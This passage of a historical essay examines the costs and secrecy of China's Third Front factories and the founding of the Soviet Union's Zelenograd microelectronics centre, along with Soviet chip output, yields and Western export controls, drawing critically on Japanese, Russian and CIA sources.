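One reason for the failure was a rush to build small plants everywhere. The number of electronics enterprises in China rose from 461 in 1965 to 2,531 in 1970. The central government ran only 80 of the new enterprises, while provinces, cities and counties ran nearly 2,000. The Third Front contributed to the increase, but most of the new enterprises cannot have been ministry plants in remote valleys.

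The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Chinese Semiconductors under the Cultural Revolution* describes the Xicheng District Semiconductor Device Factory, in the middle of Beijing, which its Japanese author visited in the 1970s. Sixty housewives were growing silicon crystals and making transistors and diodes there. Their workshop had originally made goods such as household chimneys, and they learned the basics in classes at nearby Tsinghua University before work. Other people joked that they might as well try to make ducks fly, and the results were poor.

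Politics also cut off the supply of trained people. From 1966 to 1976, about half of one per cent of construction spending on electronics went to education. The industry's colleges admitted no students until 1971, and many factories closed their own training classes after critics attacked them for putting expertise above politics. The shortage affected plants in Shanghai as much as those in Gansu.

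Output could recover without moving the factories. In late 1972 Zhou Enlai told the industry to serve civilian as well as military customers. The next year it delivered 480,000 pieces of equipment for farming, fishing, oil, transport and similar uses, about fifteen times as many as in 1972. Only the orders had changed, though this was a narrow category with a low starting point.

戴 (Dai Hui), writing in the Chinese trade press, calls factory 742 in Wuxi, an industrial city near Shanghai, the country's first chip producer of real scale. Between 1980 and 1982 it spent 66 million dollars on a Toshiba production line for three-inch wafers with five-micrometre features. The line could process 10,000 wafers a month and turn out 26 million circuits a year, all for television sets. A good location was not enough to achieve this, since Beijing and Shanghai had the same advantages and had managed nothing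 similar. Wuxi also had a complete line from one experienced supplier and demand for televisions. Nobody tried a line like that in a mountain valley, so it is unknown whether it would have worked there.

### Counting the cost

The Japanese economist 丸川 (Marukawa Tomoo, 1993) gives the fullest accounting in *中国の「三線建設」（I）* ("China's Third Front Construction"). He finds that the state invested about 127 billion yuan in the 11 Third Front provinces between 1965 and 1975, or 43.5 per cent of the country's construction investment. Some of this went to projects that had nothing to do with war. Only about 16 per cent went to arms factories and military research, while transport and communications took about 20 per cent, energy 17 per cent, and steel, chemicals and other materials more than 20 per cent. The planners had to build almost everything an arms factory depends on so that the region could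 turn its own ore into weapons.

A Chinese economist whose article Naughton read in 1982 lamented that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front. That would be nearly four-fifths of 丸川's spending total, which is implausibly high because many of the railways, mines and power stations kept working. The economist probably chose a round number to shock readers.

Spending totals also leave out some of the resources the programme used. Naughton points out that it took some of the best workers and most sophisticated machines in China. At the country's only real car factory, in Changchun, the most skilled workers competed for places at the new plant in the Hubei mountains. Finance Ministry rules that Hu found in the archive required a mother factory to pay from its own budget to move the people it gave up and to dismantle, pack and ship the equipment.

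丸川 (1993), in *中国の「三線建設」（II）*, the second part of his study, tries to estimate the output that China lost. Between 1966 and 1975 the state put 68.8 billion yuan into heavy industry in the Third Front provinces. For each yuan invested, annual output there was only 0.445 yuan higher in 1975 than in 1965. For the rest of Chinese industry, he calculates an average gain of 3.43 yuan. Had the money gone there and earned the same return, output in 1975 would have been higher by

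$$68.8 \times (3.43 - 0.445) \approx 205 \text{ billion yuan},$$

or 64 per cent. Put the other way round, the Third Front left Chinese industry nearly 40 per cent smaller than it could have been.

That is almost certainly too high. The average of 3.43 depends heavily on light industry, such as textiles and food, which earned more than five yuan per yuan invested outside the Third Front. 丸川's calculation implies that some 40 billion yuan of the money would have gone to light industry, but the whole country invested less than 15 billion in it over the decade. Mills would have run short of cotton and customers long before absorbing that much, and returns would have dropped.

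His table also allows a more cautious calculation. Heavy industry outside the Third Front gained 1.18 yuan per yuan invested. If the 68.8 billion had gone to the same kind of industry in better places, output in 1975 would have been about 16 per cent higher, so the programme lowered it by about 14 per cent. Most of the gap between 14 and 40 per cent comes from preferring steel and weapons to consumer goods, a choice Mao's government could also have made on the coast. Even the lower figure includes everything that went wrong in the interior, from bad sites to unfinished factories.

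### Idle plants and relocations

A 1985 survey of about 2,000 Third Front enterprises and institutes found that 48 per cent were sound and reasonably efficient. Another 45 per cent were basically complete but could not use their full capacity. The remaining 7 per cent had such serious problems, especially with their sites, that they had no future.

Figures on the use of machinery are much worse. In August 1987 about 70 per cent of the equipment in the region's military factories was idle. At Base 083 in 1983, only about 16 per cent was in use. The 1985 survey was more favourable partly because it included mines, power stations and civilian factories. Officials were also judging projects that their own ministries had built, and a plant could count as successfully built even if it had almost no work.

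In 1983 the central government set up an office in Chengdu to reorganise the programme's factories. 丸川's later essay *「三線建設」と中国西部地域の現在* ("The Third Front and Western China Today") reports that the office relocated or closed 118 enterprises and institutes between 1986 and 1990 and another 115 in the following five years, and that moves were still going on under the plan for 2001 to 2005. It took more than twenty years to correct the worst choices of site, after about eight years of serious construction.

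A factory that moved was supposed to go to a small or medium-sized city close to its old site, and Yonghong's short move from Qin'an to Tianshui fits this rule. Factories were not allowed to return to the coast. Jiang Zemin told the enterprises in 1991 that they could open outposts there but must not abandon the interior. Some plants moved to large cities anyway. Guangyuan, a poor and mountainous district in northern Sichuan, had received 15 plants and institutes that made radar and other military electronics, and most of them moved to the city of Mianyang or to the edge of Chengdu. Other enterprises won approval to move and then did nothing for five years. 丸川 thinks their employees had come to feel that the state had sent them to a bad place and should get them out.

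### What the interior gained

The programme had some lasting benefits. 丸川, who calls it an unnecessary detour for the Chinese economy, accepts that its railways joined the southwest to the rest of the country, that its mines opened up resources, and that Sichuan and Shaanxi gained engineering industries they had lacked. The strongest example is probably Southwest Aluminium in Chongqing, which the state began building in July 1965. An engineer there told Chongqing Daily's *西南铝* (2024) that the plant supplies more than half of the aluminium in the C919, China's new airliner. The plant underwent a major expansion in the 1980s and had added modern rolling lines by the early 2000s, so its success is only partly due to the original investment.

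The railways also have a mixed record. Naughton notes that 2,100 workers died building the line from Chengdu to Kunming, that engineers had to rebuild many stretches to correct design errors, and that the modern route abandons about a quarter of the original.

Income per head in the region fell relative to the national average during the Third Front, which suggests that the programme did not benefit local people. Between 1965 and 1975 it fell from 74 to 58 per cent of the average in Sichuan and from 63 to 41 per cent in Guizhou. 丸川 attributes this to the factories buying little from local suppliers and selling little to local customers. His figures stop in 1975, so they cannot rule out a slower benefit through skills and infrastructure.

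Scholars at Sichuan's academy of social sciences argue that the programme succeeded both as defence and as a correction to the crowding of industry on the coast. They say its factories ran into trouble because the state shifted its support to the coast too abruptly after 1978. Losing orders and investment did hurt the factories, but a plant that can survive only while the state keeps buying is a continuing cost, and they do not say who should have kept paying. 丸川 adds that Sichuan economists often praise the programme in print without seeming to believe it.

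The military return is also doubtful. Naughton writes that the factories never provided any concrete military benefit. 丸川 argues that a programme which started with railways and mines could not have been ready for a war in the mid-1960s, and that sites in the hills nearer to existing steel towns such as Wuhan and Taiyuan would have been usable sooner. The factories were also losing value as a reserve, because idle machines rust and idle workers lose their skills.

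The losses may partly explain why the secrecy lasted. Naughton describes the programme's cost as a taboo subject in China, where films and books celebrate the workers' sacrifices. Around 2000, an official in Sichuan who learned that Marukawa (丸川) had written about the Third Front asked him whether he was investigating state secrets. Marukawa, who had relied almost entirely on published sources, suspected that officials wanted to hide a serious policy failure as much as to protect military information.

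### Separating hiding from haste and remoteness

No source gives the cost of concealment alone, which would be the useful figure for a government thinking of hiding a factory today. That cost is hard to separate from the costs of remoteness and haste, because the same order often required a remote site, concealment and a quick start. The costs are easier to separate in a few individual cases than in the totals.

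Factories were put in caves only to protect and hide them, and the damp ruined machines and gave workers occupational diseases. Landslides and floods destroyed some mountain factories, though proper site surveys would have found many of these dangers in advance. The 7 per cent of enterprises written off in the 1985 survey roughly indicate how often a site was beyond saving. The siting rule probably also accounts for part of the 45 per cent that underperformed, because it made water, power and transport more expensive, but nobody has measured how large a part.

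Haste explains much of the rest. 丸川 shows that ministries sent out survey teams from August 1964 and had fixed most of the major sites by the middle of 1965, without an overall plan. Many ministries took the chance to revive projects that the government had cancelled after the Great Leap Forward. Mao objected in June 1965 that the planned spending was too high and that factories should not be scattered, but by then much of the work had started. At Wuyang in Henan, the state planned a giant steelworks around a local iron mine and spent 700 million yuan on it. It then found that the ore contained uranium and could not be used for iron, so the plant would have failed even in an accessible location.

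The Cultural Revolution disrupted construction across the whole country. In 1968 only about 46 per cent of construction spending produced usable buildings and equipment. The average for 1966 to 1970 was just under 60 per cent, the lowest for any five-year plan up to then. Factional fighting stopped work at some sites, and the planning system that supplied all of them barely functioned.

The military plants also had too few orders. In 1987, 70 per cent of their equipment stood idle, compared with 40 per cent at civilian machinery factories in the same region. Both groups were far from the coast. If the civilian plants were no better located on average, which is uncertain, much of the difference arose because the army had stopped buying.

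Comparing firms within the west shows the effect of remoteness. The region's more dynamic state companies around 2000 included Chang'an, which made small cars with Suzuki, the television maker Changhong and the motorcycle maker Jialing. All three were older than the Third Front and stood on flat land near large cities. Guizhou Aviation, a typical Third Front enterprise in a remote part of its province, also made small cars with a Japanese partner, but it struggled. One of its engine plants had 3,000 employees and no work. Location explains only part of the contrast, because the older firms also had longer histories.

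Two factories hidden near cities come closer to showing the effects of concealment without remoteness. After 1972 the government built a petrochemical works with imported technology among hills on the outskirts of Beijing, apparently because planners were still following the Third Front's siting rule out of habit. The hills trapped so much smoke that visibility was poor even in daytime, but the works kept running. In 1965, local authorities in Yibin, Sichuan, hid a small electric motor factory between hills a short distance from the town. It had about twice the staff it needed, yet it had never made a loss by the time its 620 employees bought it in 1996. Both plants had a nearby city to provide the suppliers, housing and skilled people that the factories in remote valleys lacked.

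## Zelenograd: how the Soviet microelectronics city was built and guarded

The Soviet Union put its microelectronics centre in a town about 40 kilometres from central Moscow, with a main road and a railway line to the capital. This put its institutes much closer to a big city than the factories in the Guizhou valleys were. The town was already being built for another purpose when the electronics industry took it over. The state had not kept the town secret, so the industry had to conceal anything it wanted to hide within a publicly known place.

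*Stillborn Environments* (Vysokovskii 1995) dates Zelenograd to March 1958, when the Council of Ministers decided to build a satellite of Moscow near Kryukovo railway station. Vysokovskii is an urban planner, and deputies from the town council asked him around 1990 for help with the town's problems. The site was a pine forest. Igor Rozhin, the first chief architect, had visited the new towns around London and designed low blocks of flats among the trees. He lost his post after refusing to add a fifth storey to them.

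Nobody gave much thought to where Zelenograd's residents would work. The plans included a bearing factory and a clothing factory, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alexander Shokin* (2013). The interviewee is a laser engineer whose father, also called Alexander Shokin, ran the Soviet electronics industry for almost 25 years. In 1961 the elder Shokin became head of the State Committee for Electronic Technology, which became a ministry in 1965.

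By early 1962 the builders were putting up housing but hardly any workplaces. Malashevich and Malashevich report in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* that officials raised the problem that March at the annual review of Moscow's building projects, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that they should discuss microelectronics. One of the two works for Angstrem, a chip plant in the town, so this is an insider's history.

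KB-1, a Moscow bureau that designed air and missile defences, may have wanted the site first. It had set up the country's first microelectronics laboratory in 1960. Shokin's son heard from former employees that KB-1 had hoped to take over the whole town, and he thinks it gave up because the task was too big.

On 8 August 1962 the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers signed a decree assigning the town to microelectronics. Fifty years later, Shokin's son said the government had still not published it. The town was then called Sputnik ("satellite"). Malashevich and Malashevich write that it was renamed Zelenograd ("green city") in 1963, but Vysokovskii dates the change to 1958.

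### Institutes, pilot plants and a university

Shokin wanted to bring materials, machines and circuit designers together in one self-contained centre, which would also design computers and their software. Each institute would develop a product or process, and a pilot plant beside it would make the first batches. The design would then go to a serial plant elsewhere in the country for mass production.

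The decree provided for five institutes and three pilot plants. The centre soon outgrew that plan, as the list in Malashevich and Malashevich shows:

| Founded | Organisation | Main task | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Institute of Microdevices | Thin-film circuits and small equipment | Komponent |
| 1962 | Institute of Precision Machine Building | Machines for making and testing chips | Elion |
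| 1963 | Institute of Precision Technology | Thick-film circuits, later semiconductor chips | Angstrem |
| 1963 | Institute of Materials | Special materials | Elma |
| 1964 | Institute of Molecular Electronics | Semiconductor chips | Mikron |
| 1964 | Institute of Physical Problems | Research | – |
| 1965 | Moscow Institute of Electronic Technology | University training | Proton (1972) |
| 1968 | Central bureau for the use of integrated circuits | Advice to equipment makers | – |
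| 1969 | Specialised computer centre | Computer design | Logika (1975) |

The first organisations started work in school buildings because their own were not ready. The team that became the Institute of Molecular Electronics came from Pulsar, a Moscow institute developing silicon technology. The team borrowed rooms from the machine-building institute and practised by putting one of Pulsar's transistors into production.

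The decree allowed the centre to recruit specialists from anywhere in the Soviet Union. Even so, Vysokovskii estimates that 60 to 65 per cent of the town's first residents were Muscovites. Shokin went there at least once a week to inspect the building work, including the housing. He also looked at the earlier Moscow buildings of the architect who then got the job of designing the town.

The centre employed 12,800 people at the start of 1971. In 1976 the state made it the core of a group of 39 enterprises in several cities, with almost 80,000 employees. The increase does not measure Zelenograd's own growth, because the second figure includes plants elsewhere. Malashevich and Malashevich call the Zelenograd centre the peak of a huge iceberg, as Shokin's programme had also created or converted institutes and factories in Minsk, Kiev, Riga, Vilnius, Voronezh and other cities.

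### The two Americans

Many Western accounts credit Zelenograd to two American engineers, Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr. During the Second World War they belonged to the spy ring of Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. One of their Soviet case officers said the two men copied more than 9,000 pages of secret documents on radars, bombsights and other weapons (Usdin 2005, *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates*). Both escaped in 1950 as the FBI closed in on the ring. Soviet intelligence gave them new identities in eastern Europe, Sarant as Filipp Staros and Barr as Joseph Berg, supposedly a South African. Barr's Czech wife learned he was American only after 20 years of marriage.

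In January 1956 they moved to Leningrad to run a secret laboratory known by a mailbox number. It grew into a design bureau with more than 800 employees. Staros led it and lectured officials and engineers on the future of microelectronics.

*The American connection to Soviet microelectronics*, Kuchment's 1985 article in *Physics Today*, is based on interviews with Soviet émigrés who had worked for Staros. According to the article, Shokin asked Staros to plan the new centre. Eric Firdman, one of the émigrés, said that a group of five to ten people under Staros had worked out the whole project and that Khrushchev had given Staros carte blanche. They modelled the centre on the laboratories of American companies such as IBM and Texas Instruments. In the subtitle of a later book, Usdin wrote that the two men "Founded the Soviet Silicon Valley". *The Origins of Zelenograd* (2005), the Computer History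 Museum's notice for one of his talks, also credits them with managing the building of the postwar Soviet military machine.

Veterans of Zelenograd remember it differently. In February 1963 Fyodor Lukin, from KB-1, became the centre's director, and Staros, who had wanted the job, became his deputy for science. I. N. Bukreev, the first director of the Institute of Microdevices, recalled that Staros used his office in the town only three or four times, for an hour or so, and was gone by the summer of 1963. V. S. Sergeev, who directed the Institute of Precision Technology, said the two Americans had zero technical influence.

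The émigrés gave another reason for Staros's absence. Party officials in Leningrad objected to a foreigner running a secret bureau and hiring Jews and non-members on merit, so he had to stay there to defend it. In early October 1964 he wrote to Khrushchev to complain about them and about Shokin. Khrushchev fell from power days later, and the letter reached Shokin. According to one émigré, Shokin told Staros that the Communist Party had created Soviet microelectronics and that he had better realise it soon. Staros lost his Zelenograd post in early 1965 according to Kuchment, or in 1964 according to Malashevich and Malashevich.

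The two sides agree more about how Khrushchev came to approve the centre. On 4 May 1962 he was in Leningrad for a meeting on building warships, and Shokin had arranged for him to visit Staros's bureau on the way. Staros showed him a desktop computer and a tiny radio. The radio, which Khrushchev put in his ear, impressed him most. Galperin, a former deputy of Staros, therefore has reason to say in the memoir *Whale Jump* that the decision was made there. But Shokin had gone to Leningrad the day before, and photographs show him there correcting a draft of the decree. Shokin's son told the Computer History Museum that his father had probably also prompted Staros to write to Khrushchev about microelectronics.

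Firdman is a weak source on the planning. According to Kuchment, he joined the bureau in 1964, two years after the decree, so unless that date is wrong, he was repeating what older colleagues had told him. The veterans had their own loyalties, and several had been Staros's rivals.

Modern chips descend from the planar process, which forms all the transistors in the flat surface of a silicon wafer. Pulsar developed the Soviet version, and a team there under Boris Malin made a planar chip by about 1965. Staros's bureau, by contrast, was good at taking finished transistors out of their cases and packing them tightly on small boards, and at building compact memories from magnetic plates. Shokin's son concludes that the Americans contributed something to computing but almost nothing to chip technology.

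Sergeev's "zero" is still unfair. Bukreev mocked the legend of Staros as the founder, but he also said that the Leningrad bureau had trained his staff and in 1963 gave him four machines for depositing thin films. He thought his institute would have lost two or three years without them. Angstrem also mass-produced one of the bureau's memory devices from 1966.

Most likely, Shokin planned the centre and used Staros to win support for it, and Staros then gave it useful early help. No one knows who first had the idea. Shokin's son, who had every reason to credit his father, allowed that it might have been the two Americans. Drafts of the decree might settle the question, but the state keeps even the final text secret, so historians have to choose between conflicting recollections.

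### Who could go there

Foreigners had very little chance of seeing Zelenograd. The CIA's *Soviet Restrictions on Travel by Foreigners* (1966) includes a translation of the July 1966 note in which the Soviet Foreign Ministry told embassies which places were closed. Under the note, foreigners could travel within 40 kilometres of central Moscow without giving notice, except in several whole districts. Two of these, Khimki and Solnechnogorsk, lay along the Leningrad road on either side of Zelenograd. Foreigners could drive along the road to Leningrad or a few permitted places, such as the town of Klin, but could not explore the country beside it.

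The note does not mention Zelenograd. The town was officially a district of Moscow, which was open, but the land around Zelenograd was closed. A foreigner who tried to drive there would probably not have got far, because the police watched foreigners' cars and quickly turned them back from side roads. Under a law of August 1966, ordinary travellers who strayed more than twice faced a fine of at least 50 roubles or up to a year's confinement, and diplomats risked expulsion. Soviet rules had also restricted photography since 1954.

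Closing a whole district revealed less than closing a single town. CIA analysts studied each new list of closed areas for clues, and where they could not explain a closure, they wondered whether it hid a missile site. If the list had named Zelenograd, they would have known the town was worth investigating, but they could learn much less from the closure of the rural district around it.

Other Soviet science towns were easier to visit. Foreign delegations toured Akademgorodok even while neighbouring Novosibirsk was officially closed. The 1966 note opened Novosibirsk and Dubna, a physics town north of Moscow, but not Zelenograd, perhaps because Zelenograd's research led directly to military equipment.

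Zelenograd was well known to Soviet citizens. Vysokovskii writes that official propaganda gave it generous press coverage and awards. A youth magazine called it a little island of communism, a leading art journal devoted an article to it in 1970, and its architects won a State Prize in 1975. Residents founded the Zelenograd Museum in 1969, when the town was barely ten years old, to preserve its history. Zelenograd had the rights of an independent town, and about 175,000 people lived there by the early 1990s.

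Life was very different in a nuclear city that the state had left off the map. Gateway to Russia quotes Nadezhda Kutepova, who grew up in one and spent summer holidays in the 1970s and 1980s with her grandmother, who lived elsewhere. Her parents told her never to say where she was from and to get away from anyone who asked. Her birth certificate listed her birthplace as Chelyabinsk, a large city, so the document did not reveal the closed city.

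Zelenograd was closed to foreigners but was not a closed city like Arzamas-16. Soviet authorities could tell citizens about its forest, its flats and the prizes its architects won, while keeping the institutes' work secret. The institutes presumably had passes, guards and first departments, like other defence establishments.

### What the state chose to show

In the second half of 1963 Bukreev's institute designed a radio called the Micro. It measured 43 by 30 by 7.5 millimetres without its controls, and the user listened through an earpiece. Angstrem began making it in 1964, and a factory in Minsk later took over production. Malashevich and Malashevich give a figure of 80,000 sets, though it is unclear how many Angstrem made.

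The government sold the Micro for hard currency in France and Britain. Khrushchev took some abroad and gave them to Egyptian President Gamal Abdel Nasser and Queen Elizabeth. Bukreev took one to a congress of radio engineers in the United States in 1964. Malashevich and Malashevich say it caused a world sensation, with newspapers asking how the Soviet Union had overtaken America, but they do not name the newspapers.

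Any foreign engineer could buy a Micro and take it apart. It contained a hybrid circuit, a small plate with thin films deposited on it as wiring and other parts, and tiny separate components attached. An expert could have judged from it how well Soviet workers deposited these films, but could have learned little about whether they could make a complete circuit in one piece of silicon. Mikron released its first such chip only in 1965.

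The state was also willing to show off the desktop computer that had impressed Khrushchev. In 1966 the American trade magazine *Control Engineering* called it exceptional for its small size and low power consumption. But Soviet publications credited it to a "Comrade Filippov". They first printed Staros's name in 1969, when he shared a State Prize, and that name was also false. Kuchment identified him as Sarant in 1983 after happening to see a book review about the Rosenbergs.

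A more revealing disclosure came at the start of the 1970s, when K. A. Valiev, the director of the Institute of Molecular Electronics, visited the American chip maker Motorola. He showed its experts samples of his institute's series 500 chips, which were counterparts of a Motorola circuit family. According to Malashevich and Malashevich, the experts found that the layout was identical to theirs and that the Soviet chips were faster.

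The story comes from the Soviet side, and a director on such a visit would have taken his best samples. But if it is even roughly true, Valiev revealed more to an American company than a spy could easily have found out. Motorola's engineers could have learned from the samples that the institute had reproduced their design, how small it could make the circuit features and how well the finished chips worked, but not how many chips it had discarded to get them or how many the plants made in a year.

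At Zelenograd, the Soviet Union thus gave up almost all secrecy about two of the four things a state can hide about a factory. The town's existence and location were public, although Kuchment reports that all the decisions to set up the centre were classified. The state hid the products selectively, letting the radio be sold in Paris while keeping the military work secret. In 1966 the government was preparing to develop a new air defence system, the S-300, and the Institute of Molecular Electronics had to supply its chips. Shokin's son called this the task for which Zelenograd really existed.

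Output was the best protected of the four. Neither the radio nor the samples at Motorola showed how many chips the plants made, which inspectors counting chips would need to know.

### What concentration gained and exposed

Having the institutes and factories in one town made the centre quick to start. The machine-building institute had its first equipment for depositing thin films by May 1963, the Institute of Microdevices had designed the radio by the end of that year, and Angstrem was producing it in 1964, two years after the decree. Yongguang, in Guizhou, began work about four years after the first arrivals. By 1966 Elma was supplying 15 kinds of special material, and Elion was making 20 types of machine. A chip engineer with a contaminated material or a faulty machine could talk to its makers without leaving town.

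The comparison with Guizhou makes Zelenograd look slightly better than it should, because Zelenograd's institutes took over ideas and trained people from Pulsar, KB-1 and Leningrad and did not have to build during a Cultural Revolution. Bukreev's two or three saved years came from Leningrad's machines, so Zelenograd needed outside help at first, even though it was designed to be self-contained.

Residents also tended to stay. In a 1991 survey by Vysokovskii's institute, 85 per cent of residents had lived in Zelenograd for more than ten years or had been born there. This let the plants build up skill, which matters in an industry where much of the know-how is never written down. It probably helped secrecy too, since fewer people took what they knew elsewhere.

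The drawback was that the Soviet Union had put much of its chip research in one easily found town. Bombers attacking Moscow could also have destroyed Zelenograd and killed the specialists needed to rebuild it. Once a foreign intelligence analyst had connected the town's name with microelectronics, he knew where to look for institutes, a university, machine builders and materials suppliers, without having to search a whole mountain province.

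Although the research was concentrated in one town, knowledge of it spread. The institutes had to send their designs to serial plants all over the country, and the bureau that opened in 1968 was meant to help equipment makers use the chips. Engineers at Staros's old bureau in Leningrad also knew a good deal about the centre. Some of them emigrated and talked, and by 1985 American readers could learn from Kuchment that Zelenograd had several research institutes, design bureaus, a technical college and a production plant.

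The arrangement also required the serial plants to have enough capacity, and they did not. The ministry made up some of the shortfall by ordering the Zelenograd pilot plants to produce chips in quantity. The institutes had relied on those plants to test new materials, processes and machines, and could now do much less testing. Malashevich and Malashevich call this the start of a fatal decline.

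## Soviet chip output and its dependence on foreign technology

When the ministry ordered Zelenograd's pilot plants to make chips in quantity, the plants already had many designs to produce. According to Malashevich and Malashevich, Angstrem and Mikron were making more than 200 types of chip in 1969, and the centre had designed 1,020 types by 1975. The American spacecraft Apollo 8 carried a computer full of chips round the Moon and back in December 1968, so they are wrong to say that Angstrem's "Tropa" circuits, which made the trip in 1969, were the first to do so. This small error is a reason to check their larger claim that between 1964 and 1980 Zelenograd's designs were at most three years behind the best in the world, and sometimes ahead.

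### The race with Intel

Their best evidence is memory chips. A memory chip repeats one cell thousands of times, so manufacturers use it to work out each new process, and its capacity in bits is a convenient measure of progress. Intel brought out a chip storing about 4,000 bits (4K) in 1974, and Angstrem followed in 1975. Intel's 16K chip appeared in 1977 and Angstrem's at the beginning of 1978. In 1979, by this account, both put 64K memory on the market at almost the same time.

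CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR* (2022), by the collector Vladimir Yakovlev, has similar dates for the first two chips. But Yakovlev gives 1975 as the year Angstrem designed the 4K chip and mass production began, which would have been remarkably quick. Angstrem modelled its 16K chip on one from Mostek, another American firm, so Intel's launch date does not show how long the Soviet engineers took. In a later paper, *Начала микроэлектроники* ("The Beginnings of Microelectronics"), Boris Malashevich accepts that the Soviet Union was at first three years behind in planar chips.

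American estimates of the lag were longer. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put it at three to five years for memory chips and four to six for microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations. The analysts compared when civilian customers first received equivalent products, and thought that counting volume and quality would add at least several years. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) covered the subject again, at a time when Soviet engineers were working hard to raise the yield of 64K chips.

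| Memory chip | Intel's launch | Russian writers' date for Angstrem | CIA on Soviet supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 1974 | 1975 | – |
| 16K | 1977 | Early 1978 | Adequate by mid-1980 |
| 64K | 1979 | 1979 | Probably samples by the early 1980s; low yields in 1987 |
| 256K | – | Experimental batches, 1986–88 | First series production in 1987 |

The two sets of dates are mostly consistent if the Russian ones mark the first working chips and the American ones mark when customers could get them. The 16K chip took about two and a half years to go from the first working chips to customers. The 64K chip was still giving trouble eight years after its supposed launch. A Soviet design could therefore appear almost as early as its American rival but reach customers many years later.

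The CIA's method may overstate the lag for weapons. Soviet weapon builders often installed new chips that were still in prototype production, whereas American ones usually waited for full-scale production. The army could have been using a scarce chip before any civilian computer maker received it.

### How many chips worked

The CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974) estimates that Soviet factories made 45 million chips on single pieces of semiconductor and another 40 million hybrids in 1972. American factories made 350 million chips in 1969, according to the economist A. Brykin's *Причины системных проблем в развитии радиоэлектронной и электронной промышленности России* ("Causes of Systemic Problems in the Development of Russia's Electronics Industry", 2021). Brykin nevertheless ranks the Soviet Union third in the world by volume of electronics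 at the end of the 1970s.

The number of usable chips was probably much smaller than 85 million. The CIA had almost no information on yield, but its analysts drew this conclusion because Soviet civilian equipment could have used at most 8 million chips that year and few weapons used chips yet. The mismatch could also mean that they had overestimated the total. They did have other evidence of poor quality, including a report that workers had to strip three unfinished R-20 computers for parts to get one that worked.

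Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. CIA analysts suspected, based on fragmentary information, that Soviet production was two to three orders of magnitude lower, which would be between 60,000 and 600,000 a year.

Brykin puts chip yields at 1 to 2 per cent in the Soviet Union and more than 90 per cent in the United States and Japan. If defects fall at random, a yield of 1.5 per cent means an average of 4.2 fatal defects per chip, and a yield of 90 per cent means about 0.1. For chips of the same size, Soviet wafers would have had about forty times as many fatal defects.

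Brykin does not give a source for these yields. He is describing how plants picked out chips for weapons with military inspectors watching, so he may mean the share that met military standards, not the share that worked. The CIA's 1987 study allows a rough check because it includes an estimate that Soviet plants would make more than ten times as many chips with American processes and equipment. If the average yield had been 1 to 2 per cent, raising it to 90 per cent would alone have multiplied output by at least 45. The average was therefore probably higher, and Brykin's figure is more believable for new or military-grade chips.

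Because yields were low, Angstrem salvaged partly faulty copies of its K573RF3, a 64K memory chip that users could erase with ultraviolet light. The plant blocked off the damaged part and sold the chip with half or a quarter of its capacity. Intel did the same with some of its own chips. But the Soviet chip could be rewritten only ten times, while Yakovlev gives a figure of about 1,000 for early Intel equivalents.

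Designers also divided processors among several small chips, each handling a few bits of a longer number. This "bit-slice" method was common among the 20 Soviet microprocessors that the CIA had identified by 1985, even in circuit types where Western firms considered it wasteful. It suited factories that produced many defective chips, because small chips have higher yields and workers could assemble a complete processor from those that passed testing.

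### From pilot plant to serial plant

Shokin's committee started without any serial plants, the factories that would mass-produce Zelenograd's designs. By the end of the 1960s there were large new ones in Minsk, Voronezh, Pskov and Gorky. In 1962, the year of the Zelenograd decree, the semiconductor plant in Riga had begun supplying a simple germanium chip designed by Yuri Osokin, but germanium turned out to be a dead end.

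Integral, in Minsk, was the best known of the serial plants. The journal *Elektronika* called it the largest semiconductor enterprise in Europe when introducing a 2012 interview with Integral's director, V. A. Solodukha. Integral's products ranged from single transistors to specialised chips.

The handover from institutes to factories often went badly because a process that worked in Zelenograd depended on that plant's machines and materials, and the institutes coordinated poorly with the factories. Engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to fit what the factory could make, according to the CIA's 1985 study. Its 1987 study found that weakness in volume production alone kept the Soviet Union at least three to four years behind.

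Serial plants were also expensive to keep up to date. By the 1970s a chip factory had to replace almost all its equipment every three to five years, before that equipment had paid for itself. In 1978 Zelenograd's managers drew up a re-equipment programme and drafted a decree for the party leadership to sign. Brykin writes that the money was going to land improvement and the 1980 Moscow Olympics, and that Viktor Grishin, the head of the Moscow party organisation, spoke against the decree in the Politburo. The leadership signed a much reduced version several years later.

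Malashevich and Malashevich also say that a shortage of money left the industry with too little serial production capacity, which overloaded the pilot plants. Yet the CIA wrote in 1987 of the industry's "considerable production floorspace". Both accounts can be true, because low yields use up capacity. To make the same number of good chips, a plant with a 10 per cent yield has to process nine times as many wafers as one with a 90 per cent yield, so it needs far more machines. Using the pilot plants to make up the shortfall prolonged the problem, because it reduced the testing that might have raised yields everywhere.

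### What CoCom kept out

Western firms could buy their machines and materials from specialists in several countries, but Soviet plants mostly could not because of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist states. CoCom began work in January 1950 according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), though another American report gives 1949. By the 1980s it had 15 members, including Japan and most of western Europe. The members agreed on a list of products and technical data, and exporting anything beyond its limits required a special exception.

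The list covered much more than chips. Malashevich and Malashevich mention measuring instruments, precision machines and materials, all of which the Soviet industry had to develop for itself. In the early 1970s, CIA analysts reported that the Soviet Union was making a special effort to obtain the technology for mass-producing chips, but that the controls had so far kept it from doing so.

In March 1974 President Nixon approved a policy that let American companies sell somewhat more powerful computers to communist countries but restricted the sale of the technology for making them. Gus Weiss, the White House official in charge of the study behind it, describes the policy in *The Farewell Dossier*. The government wanted some trade with the Soviet Union without helping it become a competent producer.

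The embargo had gaps. Poland had legally acquired a complete chip production line from France by 1974. Until 1980 the embargo did not cover electronics-grade silicon, and the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of it, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan.

### Buying through front companies

The fullest account of the illegal trade is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It describes two Soviet programmes. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, collected single machines, samples and documents that engineers could study or copy. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought equipment in bulk for factories to use.

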